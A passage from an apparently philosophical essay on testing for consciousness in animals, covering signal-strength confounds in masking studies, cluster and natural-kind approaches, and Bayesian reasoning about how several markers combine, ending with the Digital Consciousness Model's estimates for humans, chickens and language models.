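Signal strength is the confound that most threatens the facilitation hypothesis. In *Consciousness doesn’t do that* (2026), the philosopher Matthias Michel defines it as how well the perceiver can discriminate a feature. It differs from the physical strength of the stimulus because attention can change it while the stimulus stays the same. Michel argues that nearly all techniques that keep a stimulus out of awareness do so by weakening the signal. In the discussion below a blog post on his argument, he compares this to an experiment in which people close their eyes on the "unconscious" trials. Such an experiment would seem to show that every use of vision requires consciousness.

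He adds that harder tasks need stronger signals, just as a difference in strength between two people shows only when the weights are heavy. This is a serious problem for Birch's masking test. If a mask disrupts trace conditioning but spares delay conditioning, consciousness might be responsible, but the same result would occur if trace conditioning were harder and needed a stronger signal. Comparing complex and simple abilities under the same mask therefore cannot isolate consciousness.

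Using the same stimulus on every trial does not solve the problem either, because the internal response is still stronger, on average, on the trials that count as conscious. For the woman with a d′ of 1 and a criterion of 2, the response averages about 2.5 for the gratings she reports seeing and about 0.7 for those she does not.

Michel thinks that some abilities reappear when an unconscious signal is strong enough. Skora and colleagues found no instrumental learning from hidden symbols, but monkeys with damage to the primary visual cortex have learned to move their eyes towards a hidden area using a cue in the blind part of their visual field. The monkeys kept searching for the area after they had found it, which suggests that they did not know the cue had appeared. If so, the human result may be due to a weak signal, though Phillips could reply that the monkeys saw the cue faintly. According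 to Michel, trace conditioning has also occurred during quiet sleep and under anaesthesia.

Michel (2025) concluded in a talk that finding these abilities in animals "should not convince the skeptics one bit" until researchers do better experiments. That is too strong if it means that the human experiments count for nothing, since consciousness would also explain many of the results. But the human experiments do not favour consciousness over signal strength as an explanation.

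### Matching performance

One solution is to compare conditions in which people discriminate the stimulus equally well but differ in how aware they are of it. In 2006 Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham showed people a square or a diamond, followed by a mask that surrounded its position. This kind of mask often interferes most at intermediate delays, so accuracy can be the same at a short delay as at a longer one. People identified the shape equally well at delays of 33 and 104 milliseconds, but reported seeing it less often at 33.

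Phillips cites a simpler explanation from Ali Jannati and Vincent Di Lollo. At 33 milliseconds, the shape and the mask fuse into one figure, from which people can work out what the shape was. At 104 milliseconds, they see two separate objects. Participants may be less willing to say that they "saw the shape" in the fused figure, even if they are just as conscious of that figure. Other researchers have tried to avoid this problem with stimuli that look more alike.

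To test facilitation, an experimenter also has to check whether the difference in awareness improves some further ability. In 2015, Ai Koizumi, Brian Maniscalco and Lau ran something close to this test, using gratings that made people more confident but no more accurate. They strengthened the evidence for both the right and the wrong answer, because confidence depends more on the evidence for the chosen answer than on the evidence against it. The extra confidence did not improve cognitive control, such as holding back a response. In 2016, Jason Samaha and colleagues used a similar method and found that greater confidence did not improve working memory.

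These results count against the facilitation hypothesis only if confidence is a valid measure of consciousness, which there is good reason to doubt. GY was as willing to bet on his blind side as on his good side, although he almost never reported awareness on the blind side. Stockart and colleagues also warn that confidence differs from visibility. Phillips suspects that the stimuli looked different in the high-confidence and low-confidence conditions. Since people could presumably see the gratings in both, the experiments provide little evidence about what happens when someone does not consciously perceive a stimulus at all.

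Michel thinks that two abilities may really depend on consciousness. One is metacognition, the ability to judge one's own performance. The evidence is that GY's bets tracked his accuracy less well on his blind side, even when he was as accurate there as on his sighted side. The other is overriding an automatic response to follow a new rule. Persaud and Cowey asked GY to say where a grating had *not* appeared. On his blind side, at high contrast, he wrongly chose its actual location 62 per cent of the time. He made more of these errors as the contrast rose, so a weak signal cannot explain them.

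However, a cautious criterion might explain the errors. Phillips suggests that GY chose the location with the stronger signal unless he judged that he had seen the grating, in which case he chose the other. Since he rarely judged that he had seen anything on his blind side, this strategy would produce the errors even if he had faint experiences.

Neither ability is on Birch's original list. Overriding an automatic response resembles reversal learning, since both require people to stop doing what they would otherwise do. But GY was told the new rule and did not have to learn it from experience. The evidence from matched performance therefore offers little direct support for Birch's three candidates.

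### Whether matching removes the effect

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel objects in *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* (2026) that matching can go too far. A study of whether height helps people at basketball should not compare only players with equally long bones, because bone length is most of what makes people tall. Michel and Lau accept this about bones, but argue that consciousness and signal strength are different things because one can vary without the other, as in blindsight. Schwitzgebel replies that height can also change while bone length stays the same, since people are a centimetre or two taller in the morning than at night.

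He thinks the analogy may hold if global workspace theory is correct, because discriminating a stimulus may be one of the abilities that broadcasting makes possible. Matching people on discrimination would then remove part of consciousness. Using matched experiments as evidence against the theory would also be circular, since we can trust them only if the theory is false.

Matching can also hide a benefit if consciousness improves the ability by improving discrimination. Suppose consciously hearing a tone makes it easier to distinguish from other sounds, which helps someone learn what follows it. Consciousness then facilitates the learning, but comparing only people who distinguish the tones equally well would not show this benefit. Similarly, a study of education and income that compared only people in the same occupation would miss any effect education has on income by leading to better-paid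 work.

In the discussion below the post, Michel replies that blindsight patients can perform very well while denying awareness, so blindsight is not a small exception like the morning centimetre. He adds that some differences, such as the one in betting, remain after matching, and that anyone who rejects matching must explain why closing people's eyes is a confound but masking is not. He suggests that a global workspace theorist could at least control for differences in the signal that arise before it reaches the workspace. This is a reasonable compromise, although Schwitzgebel worries that even these early differences might be part of how consciousness has its effects.

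A benefit that remains after matching would be strong evidence for the facilitation hypothesis, because better discrimination could not explain it. If the benefit disappears, the result is ambiguous, because either signal strength was responsible for the benefit or matching removed one of the ways in which consciousness helps.

### Ten recommendations and nine open issues

Stockart and colleagues wrote their article to reduce disagreements of this kind. A group of 32 researchers with different theoretical views held three meetings and voted on how to study unconscious processing. They adopted ten recommendations, each with the support of at least two thirds of the group:

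| Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|
| Use both subjective and objective measures | The two can disagree, and readers need to know when they do |
| Make the objective measure a forced choice about the feature of interest | An easier or harder question can misjudge awareness of that feature |
| Prefer the Perceptual Awareness Scale as the subjective measure | Its four levels, from no experience to a clear one, leave room for faint experiences |
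| Collect all measures on every trial, if possible | Awareness changes from trial to trial |
| Include trials without the stimulus or feature | They show how often people report something that is not there |
| Make the measures precise enough | A short awareness test can miss awareness |
| Do not count a "brief glimpse" as unaware | The person may have consciously seen something |
| Check for the effects of misclassification | Selecting unaware people or trials can create false effects |
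| Define "unconscious processing" precisely | Researchers use the term for several different things |
| Justify the measures, and say how the conclusions would change if criticisms of them were right | Readers can then see what the conclusions depend on |

Even some of these points were contentious. The Perceptual Awareness Scale does not solve the criterion problem, which is partly why only 78 per cent of the group preferred it. More of the group, 85 per cent, agreed that trials with brief glimpses should be excluded. A minority argued that someone can glimpse a stimulus without being conscious of the feature that matters, so excluding these trials would hide some unconscious processing.

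The group could not agree on nine other issues:

- whether the subjective or the objective question should come first in a trial;
- whether people should rate their awareness of the whole stimulus or of one feature;
- whether a separate awareness test should come before the main experiment, after it or in alternating blocks;
- whether to include some clearly visible stimuli, which keep people motivated but may change how they see or report the others;
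- what to do about participants who have too few usable trials;
- whether to keep stimuli below the threshold of awareness or close to it, so that people see the same stimulus on some trials and miss it on others;
- whether to show that awareness is absent, or to look for changes that affect awareness and processing in opposite directions;
- whether to require a direct comparison of sensitivity in the two kinds of task;
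- whether to report the results of many alternative analyses.

The ten recommendations do not include performance matching. The group was mainly concerned with showing that unconscious processing occurs. An experimenter could follow all ten and still not know whether people learned better because they were conscious of the stimulus or because the signal was stronger.

In *Better methods won’t achieve consensus in consciousness science*, a commentary on the article, Phillips welcomes most of the recommendations but doubts that they will bring agreement. Even if everyone followed them, he expects that researchers would still find people who identify a stimulus better than chance while denying that they saw it, and would still disagree about whether this is unconscious perception or faint experience. They would also disagree about whether activity in the sensory areas can be enough for experience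 when a person has no cognitive access to it, because both sides can explain the same reports and behaviour. Phillips wants researchers to spend more time on these underlying questions, such as whether there is a perceptual criterion as well as a criterion for responding.

He is probably right that better measurements cannot settle what counts as consciousness. They could still answer some narrower questions that matter to Birch. For example, researchers could repeat the arrow experiment by Travers and colleagues with two kinds of arrow that people identify equally well but report seeing at different rates. They could then test whether people adjust faster to changes in the kind they report seeing more often.

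## What makes abilities a cluster rather than a list

Even an improved arrow experiment would test only one ability, whereas Birch's second premise is that several abilities form a cluster, reliably coming and going together with conscious perception of the stimulus. A researcher can complete a checklist by testing each ability separately and counting how many the animal has, but to find a cluster she has to make the abilities vary, or find cases where they already do, and see whether they vary together.

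In an invented example, she tests two species on three kinds of learning and tries several ways of hiding the stimulus:

| Procedure | A: trace conditioning | A: reversal learning | A: cross-modal learning | B: trace conditioning | B: reversal learning | B: cross-modal learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hides the stimulus | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Late mask | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
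| Early mask | fail | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| Distracting task | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | pass |

When nothing hides the stimulus, both species have all three abilities, so they do equally well on a checklist. Each also passes six of the twelve tests overall. But only species A shows a cluster. Let T be success at trace conditioning and R success at reversal learning under the same procedure. Both species succeed at reversal learning in half of the rows, so P(R) = 0.5. In species A, P(R | T) = 1, because reversal learning works whenever trace conditioning does. In species B, P(R | T) = 0.5, so success at trace conditioning gives no information about reversal learning. The same is true of every other pair of abilities in species B. A critic could explain species B's results by three unrelated mechanisms, but to explain species A's results the same way, the critic would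 have to say why the same procedures disable all three abilities. With only four rows, chance could produce either pattern, so a real study would need far more data.

Birch would look for covariation on four scales:

- Within an experiment: hiding a stimulus removes all the abilities together, and showing it again restores them.
- Across one individual's life: the abilities develop together and decline together with age.
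- Between members of a species: individuals with one of the abilities tend to have the others.
- Across species: animals with one ability usually have the rest, and lineages that evolve one soon evolve the others.

The facilitation hypothesis directly predicts only the pattern within an experiment, because it compares conscious and unconscious perception in a subject capable of both. It could be true even if the abilities developed at different ages, since an infant might be conscious for months before her brain was mature enough for reversal learning. Adults who are all conscious of the cues might also differ in reversal learning because some have better memories. In comparisons between species, close relatives often share abilities because they inherited them from the same ancestor, so wolves and dogs, for example, would count as roughly one case. The most informative lineages are those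 that evolved the abilities separately, and Birch regards collecting this evidence as a long-term project.

### Patients who cannot respond

Birch took the emphasis on clusters from Shea and Bayne's *The Vegetative State and the Science of Consciousness* (2010), which discusses patients with brain injuries. People in a vegetative state sleep and wake but show no outward sign of awareness. Researchers asked one of them, a 23-year-old woman who had been in this state for five months after a car accident, to imagine playing tennis while they scanned her brain. Her brain responded as healthy volunteers' brains did, and the response seemed to last for the thirty seconds until the researchers told her to relax. A healthy volunteer who only heard the sentence "The man played tennis" showed no such response.

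Shea and Bayne consider this fairly strong evidence that the woman was conscious, because imagining something on request looks like a voluntary action. But a patient might be conscious but unable to do anything voluntarily, and tests for hidden speech or action would miss her. Researchers could also use less demanding tests, such as checking whether a patient can learn through trace conditioning or whether her brain works harder on an ambiguous sentence than on a clear one.

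Shea and Bayne propose finding out which of these tests detect consciousness by checking whether their results agree. They define a "nomological cluster" as a set of properties that occur together more often than chance would predict, given what we already know, and are related so that finding some gives us reason to expect the others. If people who pass one test mostly pass the rest, and people who fail it mostly fail the rest, the tests may all be detecting the same thing.

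### Natural kinds

A natural kind is a category whose members resemble each other because of how the world is, rather than because of how people choose to sort things. Gold is yellow and easy to shape because of its atomic structure, and anything else with that structure will share these properties. Dirt has no such shared structure, since anything that looks and feels like dirt counts as dirt, whatever it is made of.

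Shea and Bayne suggest that consciousness may be more like hepatitis C. Doctors once knew this disease only as a form of hepatitis that spread through blood and was neither hepatitis A nor hepatitis B. They diagnosed it by testing for liver inflammation, taking the patient's history and ruling out other causes. In 1989 researchers identified the virus responsible. Doctors now test for it directly, and can use the result to correct a diagnosis based on the symptoms that first led them to the disease.

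In this example a single cause, the virus, holds the cluster together. Bayne and Shea's *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds* defines a natural kind more broadly, as any collection of natural properties that occur together more often than chance for one underlying reason. That reason might be a process in which some of the properties help cause the others, or shared ancestry, which explains why members of a biological species are alike. For consciousness, it could be a way of processing information, the electrical and chemical behaviour of neurons, or the way brains develop. If it is a way of processing information, very different brains might share it.

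### Starting from agreed cases and revising the tests

Negro and Mudrik's iterative natural kind approach begins with cases that nearly everyone accepts. Researchers run several tests on the same healthy adults awake and under anaesthesia, and calculate how well the results agree. The tests that agree form a provisional cluster. The researchers try to work out what mechanism might explain the agreement, then give the same tests to a more disputed group, such as unresponsive patients. The new results can change their view of the tests, including how they interpret the earlier results from healthy adults. They repeat this with groups less and less like the original one.

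Suppose five tests agree in healthy adults, but in patients four of them still agree while the fifth gives unrelated results. The researchers would trust the fifth test less. They might also discover that it depends on good hearing, which the healthy adults had and many of the patients lacked.

Negro and Mudrik want to give each test a weight that can differ between groups. For an unresponsive patient, following a command might count for more than passing the sniff test, which checks whether pleasant and unpleasant smells change how the patient sniffs. A formula would then turn the weighted results into a probability that the patient is conscious, even when some tests conflict. Negro and Mudrik only sketch this model and do not say how to set the weights. How much evidence each marker adds to the others is a separate problem in probability.

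Bayne and Shea think the method's main advantage is that it can correct our everyday measures of consciousness. If researchers accepted a new test only because it agreed with what people say about their experiences, they could never use it to show that someone's report was wrong. In a cluster, verbal report is one sign among many, so enough of the others could outweigh it.

But tests can also agree for the wrong reason. Anaesthesia and sleep change much more than consciousness, so tests that a sleeping person fails may detect only wakefulness. Shea and Bayne recognise this problem, and suggest also studying people with conditions such as Parkinson's disease and epilepsy, who are plausibly conscious although their brains work differently. Researchers who give more weight to tests that agree will favour tests of wakefulness as readily as tests of consciousness unless they have separated the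 two.

### What Birch adds to the method

Birch claims that conscious perception facilitates the abilities in the cluster, which lets him choose candidate abilities before anyone has studied how they cluster. Shea and Bayne do not assume that experience improves any ability, and they accept brain activity and anatomy, as well as behaviour, as signs of consciousness.

The causal claim is also riskier than Shea and Bayne's approach. If experience were only a by-product of the mechanism behind the abilities, their approach would still work, but anyone who thought that experience itself facilitates the abilities would have to give up that view.

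The philosopher Andy Mckilliam also does not rely on the causal claim in *Do Mechanisms Matter for Inferences About Consciousness?* He compares the inference to one about chillies. Someone who finds one chilli hot can infer that the others on the bush are hot, because chillies from one plant contain similar amounts of the chemical responsible. Likewise, each of us can infer experience in others who show signs of the kind of processing that comes with experience in our own case.

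The inference about chillies would fail for a branch grafted on from another variety. Mckilliam thinks a profound difference in mechanism would undermine an inference about consciousness in the same way. An animal might have the whole cluster of abilities and lose it under masking, but have a brain with only one mode of processing, where ours has separate conscious and unconscious modes. The animal might still be conscious, but its abilities would not be good evidence that it is.

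Researchers therefore need to know which differences count as profound, and Mckilliam illustrates one possible standard with mousetraps. A snap trap and a bucket with a baited, spinning beer can across the top are built very differently, but each has one part that detects a mouse and another that detains it. A sheet of glue detains mice without detecting them, so it does not work in the same way. Mckilliam would decide how much detail matters for consciousness by asking what best explains why the human abilities cluster. If a description of the processing steps explains this better than one that includes the behaviour of neurons, differences between neurons are probably unimportant. This standard would give Birch a principled way to compare a bee's brain with ours, but nobody can apply it until researchers have shown that the abilities cluster in humans.

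### Whether consciousness is one kind

Some philosophers, including Patricia Churchland, have argued that "consciousness" is a loose label for several different things. Shea and Bayne reply that their method would still work if narrower categories, such as visual experience, were natural kinds. Similarly, researchers began studying hepatitis under one label and went on to identify several viruses. If tests of consciousness fell into two groups that varied independently, that would be a discovery made using the method, not a failure of it.

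*Pluralism within limits* examines the possibility that different kinds of brain process make different contents conscious. This raises the question of how consciousness could be a single natural kind, and the paper suggests treating it as a scientific kind instead, a category that researchers find useful even if it has no natural unity. Birch could more easily accept that there are several kinds of consciousness than that there are none. His three abilities concern perception, so finding them in a bee might reveal nothing about whether it feels pain, though a bee that consciously saw a flower would still be conscious. But if the abilities do not vary together even in humans, his second premise is false.

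### Starting from humans

Bayne and Shea also discuss an objection from Phillips, who argues that researchers disagree from the start about how to measure consciousness, and that their initial choices could change how many clusters they find. For example, researchers will treat accurate guessing as a sign of consciousness if they count the blindsight patient GY's correct guesses as faintly conscious, but not if they count them as unconscious.

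Bayne and Shea answer that teams with different starting points may still converge as they add more tests, because a natural kind will keep appearing in the data. They also point out that most researchers agree on many signs of consciousness, such as verbal report and intentional action. This is a good reason to try the method, but they accept that it does not guarantee convergence. The philosopher Henry Taylor has also argued that natural kinds cannot separate consciousness from cognitive access.

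Extending the results to other species is harder to justify. When Shea and Bayne first defended the method, they relied on the fact that vegetative patients are human and so probably produce consciousness in the same way as other humans. They expected the method to be extremely difficult to apply to robots or even octopuses. *How to discover the natural kind of consciousness under population shifts* makes the similar point that assumptions which let researchers generalise from some humans to others do not automatically hold for non-humans.

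Bayne and Shea later became more hopeful, and compared the problem to the study of nitrogen. All the nitrogen we ordinarily encounter is a gas, but chemists who understand what nitrogen is can explain why it turns liquid when cold enough. In the same way, someone who knew what held the human cluster together could work out which of its signs were peculiar to humans. This is a reasonable answer once researchers know the mechanism. Until then, as Bayne and Shea concede, they might have good tests for mammals and little idea what to say about crustaceans. For a bee, the human cluster suggests what to look for, but most of the evidence has to come from how the bee's own abilities vary.

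### Whether a cluster needs a mechanism

Shea and Bayne look for whatever holds a cluster together, but the philosopher Matthew Slater, in *Natural kindness*, denies that every natural kind needs a causal mechanism behind it. He instead requires the cluster to be stable, so that when we find some of the properties we can reliably expect the rest. The abilities in Birch's cluster could then form a natural kind even if no single mechanism produced them.

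This makes it easier to show that the abilities are a natural kind but harder to infer consciousness from them. If the three kinds of learning occurred together in hundreds of species, a biologist who found two of them in a bee could predict the third and test for it. She could not test a prediction about experience in the same way, because bees cannot report it. A shared mechanism would give her a reason to predict experience anyway, but the stability of the abilities alone would not.

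### Whether the method depends on theory

*Natural kind reasoning in consciousness science* (Mckilliam, 2024) presents the method as an alternative to testing theories of consciousness. Many theories compete, and it is hard to choose between them without already knowing which systems are conscious. Mckilliam hopes to avoid this problem by repeatedly inferring the best explanation of the patterns that researchers find.

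Davoody Beni (2026), in *The flawed logic of theory-free natural kind reasoning*, objects that inference to the best explanation always relies on existing theory, so a method built on it cannot be neutral between theories. For example, suppose a mask disables all three of Birch's abilities. A global workspace theorist may think the best explanation is that the brain has stopped broadcasting the stimulus, while Phillips may think it is that the experience has become faint. Each judges the explanations partly by what they already believe about consciousness. *Kinds Without Structure Are Blind; Structure Without Kinds Is Empty* (2026) proposes supplementing the method with a search for structures that remain the same across theories.

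The objection succeeds against anyone who claims to use no theory. Mckilliam's paper on mechanisms claims only that the approach is relatively neutral, and openly assumes that introspection is not wildly unreliable and that consciousness is a natural phenomenon. Birch never claimed to do without theory either, but he needs rival camps to share whatever theory they use to judge explanations.

Negro and Mudrik describe a brain test that suggests this is sometimes possible. Researchers send a magnetic pulse into a patient's brain and measure how complex the resulting activity is. Integrated information theory inspired the test, but scientists who reject the theory can still use it because it has been very good at predicting which patients will recover consciousness. Researchers can check those predictions because some patients later wake up and talk to their doctors, but they have no comparable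 way to check a test on bees.

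## How much evidence several markers give together

Birch expects the case for consciousness to grow stronger as researchers find more of the abilities in the cluster. Whether he is right depends on why the abilities occur together. If something other than consciousness often produces all of them at once, finding a second and a third may add no evidence for consciousness, or even count slightly against it.

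### Odds and likelihood ratios

Suppose that a researcher gives an animal a 0.2 chance of being conscious before she tests it, so the odds are 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. She then finds a marker that 80 per cent of conscious systems have and 40 per cent of non-conscious ones have. (These figures are invented.) The marker is twice as probable if the animal is conscious as if it is not, so its likelihood ratio is 2. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, tells her to multiply her odds by this ratio. If C stands for "the animal is conscious" and E for the evidence, then

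P(C | E) / P(not C | E) = [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)] × [P(C) / P(not C)].

Her odds rise to 2 to 4, which is a probability of one third.

With several pieces of evidence, the odds after the first become the starting odds for the second. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning in forensics, illustrates this with a box of balls. Someone draws a white ball, puts it back, shakes the box and draws white again. Each draw multiplies the odds between two guesses about the contents by the same factor, because under either guess, the first draw doesn't change the chance of drawing white the second time.

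Statisticians call this conditional independence. Three markers are conditionally independent if, among conscious systems, having one marker doesn't change the probability of having the others, and the same is true among non-conscious systems. The markers can still be correlated across all systems. In the example, 48 per cent of all systems have any given marker, but among systems that have one marker, 53 per cent have a given second marker, because those systems are more likely to be conscious.

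### Three markers and four possible results

A researcher finds three markers in an animal. Each has a probability of 0.8 if the animal is conscious and 0.4 if it is not. She cannot work out the new odds that the animal is conscious from these figures alone, because she also needs to know how often all three markers occur together in conscious animals and in animals that are not.

**(a) Independent markers.** If the markers are conditionally independent, she can multiply their probabilities. All three occur in 0.8³ = 0.512 of conscious systems and 0.4³ = 0.064 of non-conscious ones. The combined likelihood ratio is 8, so her probability rises to 0.67.

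**(b) Redundant markers.** The three tests may measure a single ability, so that any system that passes one passes them all. Then 80% of conscious systems and 40% of non-conscious ones pass all three. The likelihood ratio is 2 and the probability that the system is conscious is 0.33, the same as after the first test.

**(c) A general ability in non-conscious systems.** Suppose that the markers are independent among conscious systems, but that 40 per cent of non-conscious systems have some general ability that yields each marker with probability 0.9. The rest show each marker with probability 0.067. Any one marker is still present in 40 per cent of non-conscious systems, but

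P(all three | not C) = 0.4 × 0.9³ + 0.6 × 0.067³ ≈ 0.292.

The ratio falls to 0.512/0.292, or about 1.75, and the probability is about 0.30, lower than the 0.33 she reached after one marker.

The first marker doubles the odds of consciousness, as before. But 90 per cent of the non-conscious systems that have it also have the general ability, so a non-conscious system with the first marker will have the second about 82 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for a conscious system. Among systems with the first two markers, 89 per cent of non-conscious ones and 80 per cent of conscious ones will have the third, so having it is mild evidence against consciousness.

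**(d) Abilities that go together only in conscious systems.** If every conscious system has either all three abilities or none, while the abilities remain independent in non-conscious systems, the ratio is 0.8/0.064 = 12.5 and the probability is 0.76.

Three markers that each double the odds of consciousness on their own may leave those odds unchanged when found together. This would happen if 40 per cent of conscious systems had all three and the other 60 per cent lacked exactly one, with each marker missing equally often, while 40 per cent of non-conscious systems had all three and the rest had none.

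Experiments that test each ability separately, like the human experiments on Birch's three candidates, cannot distinguish these cases, because the figures for each marker are the same in all of them.

### Why the abilities are correlated

Wheeler and Scheines discuss a similar problem about witnesses in *Coherence and Confirmation Through Causation*. Two people who have apparently never spoken to each other tell the police in detail how Mrs White killed her employer. Their agreement is strong evidence because it would be a remarkable coincidence if she were innocent. Then the police learn that the second witness was nowhere near the scene and only repeated what the first had told her to say. The statements still agree, but the second no longer adds any evidence.

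The same thing happens with the three markers. In the table, "association" is how many times more often all three occur together, across all systems, than they would if they were unrelated:

| Case | All three, if conscious | All three, if not conscious | Likelihood ratio | Final probability | Association |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Independent | 0.512 | 0.064 | 8 | 0.67 | 1.4 |
| (b) Redundant | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.33 | 4.3 |
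| (c) General ability in non-conscious systems | 0.512 | 0.292 | 1.75 | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| (d) Together only in conscious systems | 0.8 | 0.064 | 12.5 | 0.76 | 1.9 |

The markers are most strongly associated in (b) and (c), where they provide the least evidence. Wheeler and Scheines therefore use a different measure, focused correlation, which divides the association among cases where the hypothesis is true by the association among all cases. It is 0.82 for (d), 0.72 for (a), 0.36 for (b) and 0.33 for (c), which is also the order of the final probabilities. *Focused Correlation, confirmation, and the jigsaw puzzle of variable evidence* (Schlosshauer and Wheeler, 2010) reports that differences in focused correlation reliably track differences in support when each piece of evidence favours the hypothesis equally.

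Correlation between markers strengthens the case for consciousness only when we would not expect the same correlation in non-conscious systems. Dependence between markers is therefore not always a reason to discount them. In *Dependencies in evidential reports*, Pilditch, Hahn and colleagues (2020) criticise the usual assumption that dependent evidence is redundant, and argue that dependence can make evidence more informative. Case (d) is an example. Birch needs something like (d), but a critic who explains the cluster by memory or attention proposes something like (c).

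### One animal with all the abilities, and abilities that vary together

The evidence considered so far is that one animal has all three abilities. Evidence that the abilities covary has its own likelihood ratio.

If biologists surveyed many species and found that those with one ability usually have the others, the finding could count against Birch. In the example, where a fifth of systems are conscious, the correlation between any two abilities is 0.10 in case (a), 0.23 in (d) and 0.64 in (c). A survey that found a correlation of 0.6 would therefore favour (c), and finding all three abilities in a bee would then be weaker evidence that it is conscious. If half of the systems were conscious, the correlation in (d) would be 0.5, so biologists cannot interpret the survey without some idea of how common consciousness is.

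Covariation within one animal is easier to use. Suppose that case (c) applies and the researcher has reached a probability of 0.30 that a bee is conscious. She then finds that a mask removes all three abilities together and spares simpler ones. Nearly every non-conscious system with all three abilities has them because of the general ability, so the strength of this evidence depends on how the mask would affect that ability. If the masking result has a probability of 0.7 in a conscious bee and only 0.1 in a non-conscious one with the general ability, her probability rises to about 0.75. But if the general ability needs a strong signal and the mask weakens it, the probability for the non-conscious bee might be 0.6, and hers would rise only to 0.34.

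Repeating the experiment with the same mask makes her more certain that the effect is real. But each repeat does not multiply the odds by seven again, because once she knows how this mask affects this bee, she can predict the next result whether or not the bee is conscious. She would learn more from a procedure that might affect consciousness and the general ability differently.

### Varied evidence

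Philosophers have studied a more general version of this problem. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) states the thesis that, other things being equal, more diverse evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. Scientists mostly take this for granted. For example, when one team appeared to have measured neutrinos travelling faster than light, it asked for independent measurements. A second team measured the same neutrino beam with a different detector, and the first team's result turned out to come from a fault in its equipment.

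Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann found an exception, in which two positive results are stronger evidence when they come from the same device than from separate ones. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether bees can learn across a silent gap. Each of her devices has a 20 per cent chance of being reliable, in which case it always gives the right answer. Otherwise it gives a positive result at random 20 per cent of the time. Two positive results from separate devices multiply the odds that bees have the ability by about 5, but two from the same device multiply them by about 7. An unreliable device would rarely give two positive results in a row, so the repeated result is a good sign that the device is reliable. If unreliable devices gave positive results 60 per cent of the time, separate devices would provide stronger evidence, multiplying the odds by 2.0 rather than 1.7.

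Claveau objects that unreliable sources in science are usually biased, not random. Someone who calculates a correlation twice from the same data will get the same answer, however misleading the data are. If a smell leaks into the bees' chamber and cues their responses, every repetition will give the same false positive. On this assumption, two fully independent sources are always better than two that share their faults.

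But Claveau found that the thesis also fails when sources are partly independent, because making them slightly more independent can sometimes weaken the support they give. *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, a later article, reports that these failures can occur however likely the sources are to be unreliable. Landes (2021), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, replies that Claveau's counterexamples disappear with a better measure of independence. Variety is still a good rule of thumb, but an argument about animal consciousness cannot rest on the rule alone.

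Tests of consciousness can lack variety in two ways. They can share a fault, as when one laboratory uses the same mask and the same smells for all three kinds of learning. Even if every test works perfectly, one rival explanation could also account for all the results. This is the more serious problem for Birch, because all three of his candidates are forms of learning. Claveau mentions an older account by the philosopher Paul Horwich, which connects the value of varied evidence with its power to disconfirm alternative hypotheses. That account suggests choosing markers that a rival hypothesis would not explain.

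In case (c), suppose the researcher replaces the third learning test with a marker unrelated to the general ability, such as a response to injury. If this marker also has probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, it doubles the odds, and her probability rises to 0.49 instead of falling to 0.30. The new marker is no better than the old one when each is used alone. It helps here because a non-conscious animal that is good at learning is no more likely to show it than other non-conscious animals are.

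### Where the numbers could come from

Human experiments can help estimate how often conscious systems show a marker. If 80 per cent of adults learn trace conditioning when they can hear the tone, 0.8 is a reasonable starting estimate for humans. It may be too high for other species, since an animal could be conscious but have a poor memory.

The probability of finding a marker in a non-conscious system is harder to estimate, and the result depends heavily on it. If each marker has a probability of 0.8 in conscious systems and 0.1 in non-conscious ones, three independent markers raise the researcher's probability that a system is conscious from 0.2 to more than 0.99. If the probability in non-conscious systems is 0.7, they raise it only to 0.27. By contrast, if she keeps the probability in non-conscious systems at 0.4 and varies the one in conscious systems from 0.6 to 1, her final probability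 ranges only from 0.46 to 0.80.

Masked trials do not supply the missing figure, because they test what conscious people can do with stimuli they do not consciously perceive, not what a creature with no experience at all can do. Researchers could study systems that almost everyone regards as non-conscious, such as thermostats or severed spinal cords, but these are poor guides to a non-conscious animal with a million neurons. Researchers could sample such animals directly only if they already knew which ones were not conscious. They would also need to know how often the markers occur together in non-conscious animals, because this separates (a) from (c).

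Ratios also change from one population to another. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues distinguish three situations in *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026). First, a test may not apply to a system, as when a test that requires speech is given to a bee. Its ratio is then 1, so failing it is no evidence against consciousness. Second, a test may apply but have a competing explanation, as when a chatbot describes feelings after learning from human text. Third, a test may apply and be valid, in which case the ratios for humans are a useful starting point.

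### The Digital Consciousness Model

Two recent models are attempts to combine many indicators, which are much the same as markers, despite these gaps. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) presents one of them, developed at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The model contains 206 indicators, such as being made of carbon-based molecules or solving unfamiliar visual puzzles. These are evidence for 20 broader features, such as biological similarity and intelligence, often through narrower subfeatures. The features are in turn evidence for consciousness according to 13 "stances", which include global workspace theory and less formal views, such as that consciousness goes with seeming like a person.

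For each stance, the team judged how strongly each feature supports consciousness and how rarely non-conscious systems have it. A feature that strongly supports consciousness and is rare in non-conscious systems multiplies the odds of consciousness by about 6.7 if present and 0.3 if absent. For a feature with equally strong support that non-conscious systems usually have, the multipliers are 1.1 and 0.14. These figures come from a literature review and consultations with experts, not from counts of conscious and non-conscious systems.

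The team started every system at a one-sixth probability of being conscious. Sixteen experts, ten of whom answered only some of the questions, judged which indicators language models from 2024 have. Two did the same for chickens, and the team supplied the answers for humans and for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. When the team weighted the stances on consciousness by how plausible 13 consciousness experts found them, the median probability was 0.85 for humans, 0.49 for chickens, 0.08 for the language models and 0.006 for ELIZA. The evidence multiplied the odds by about 28 for humans, 4.6 for chickens and 0.43 for the language models. Under individual stances, the probability for the language models ranged from 0.02 to 0.57.

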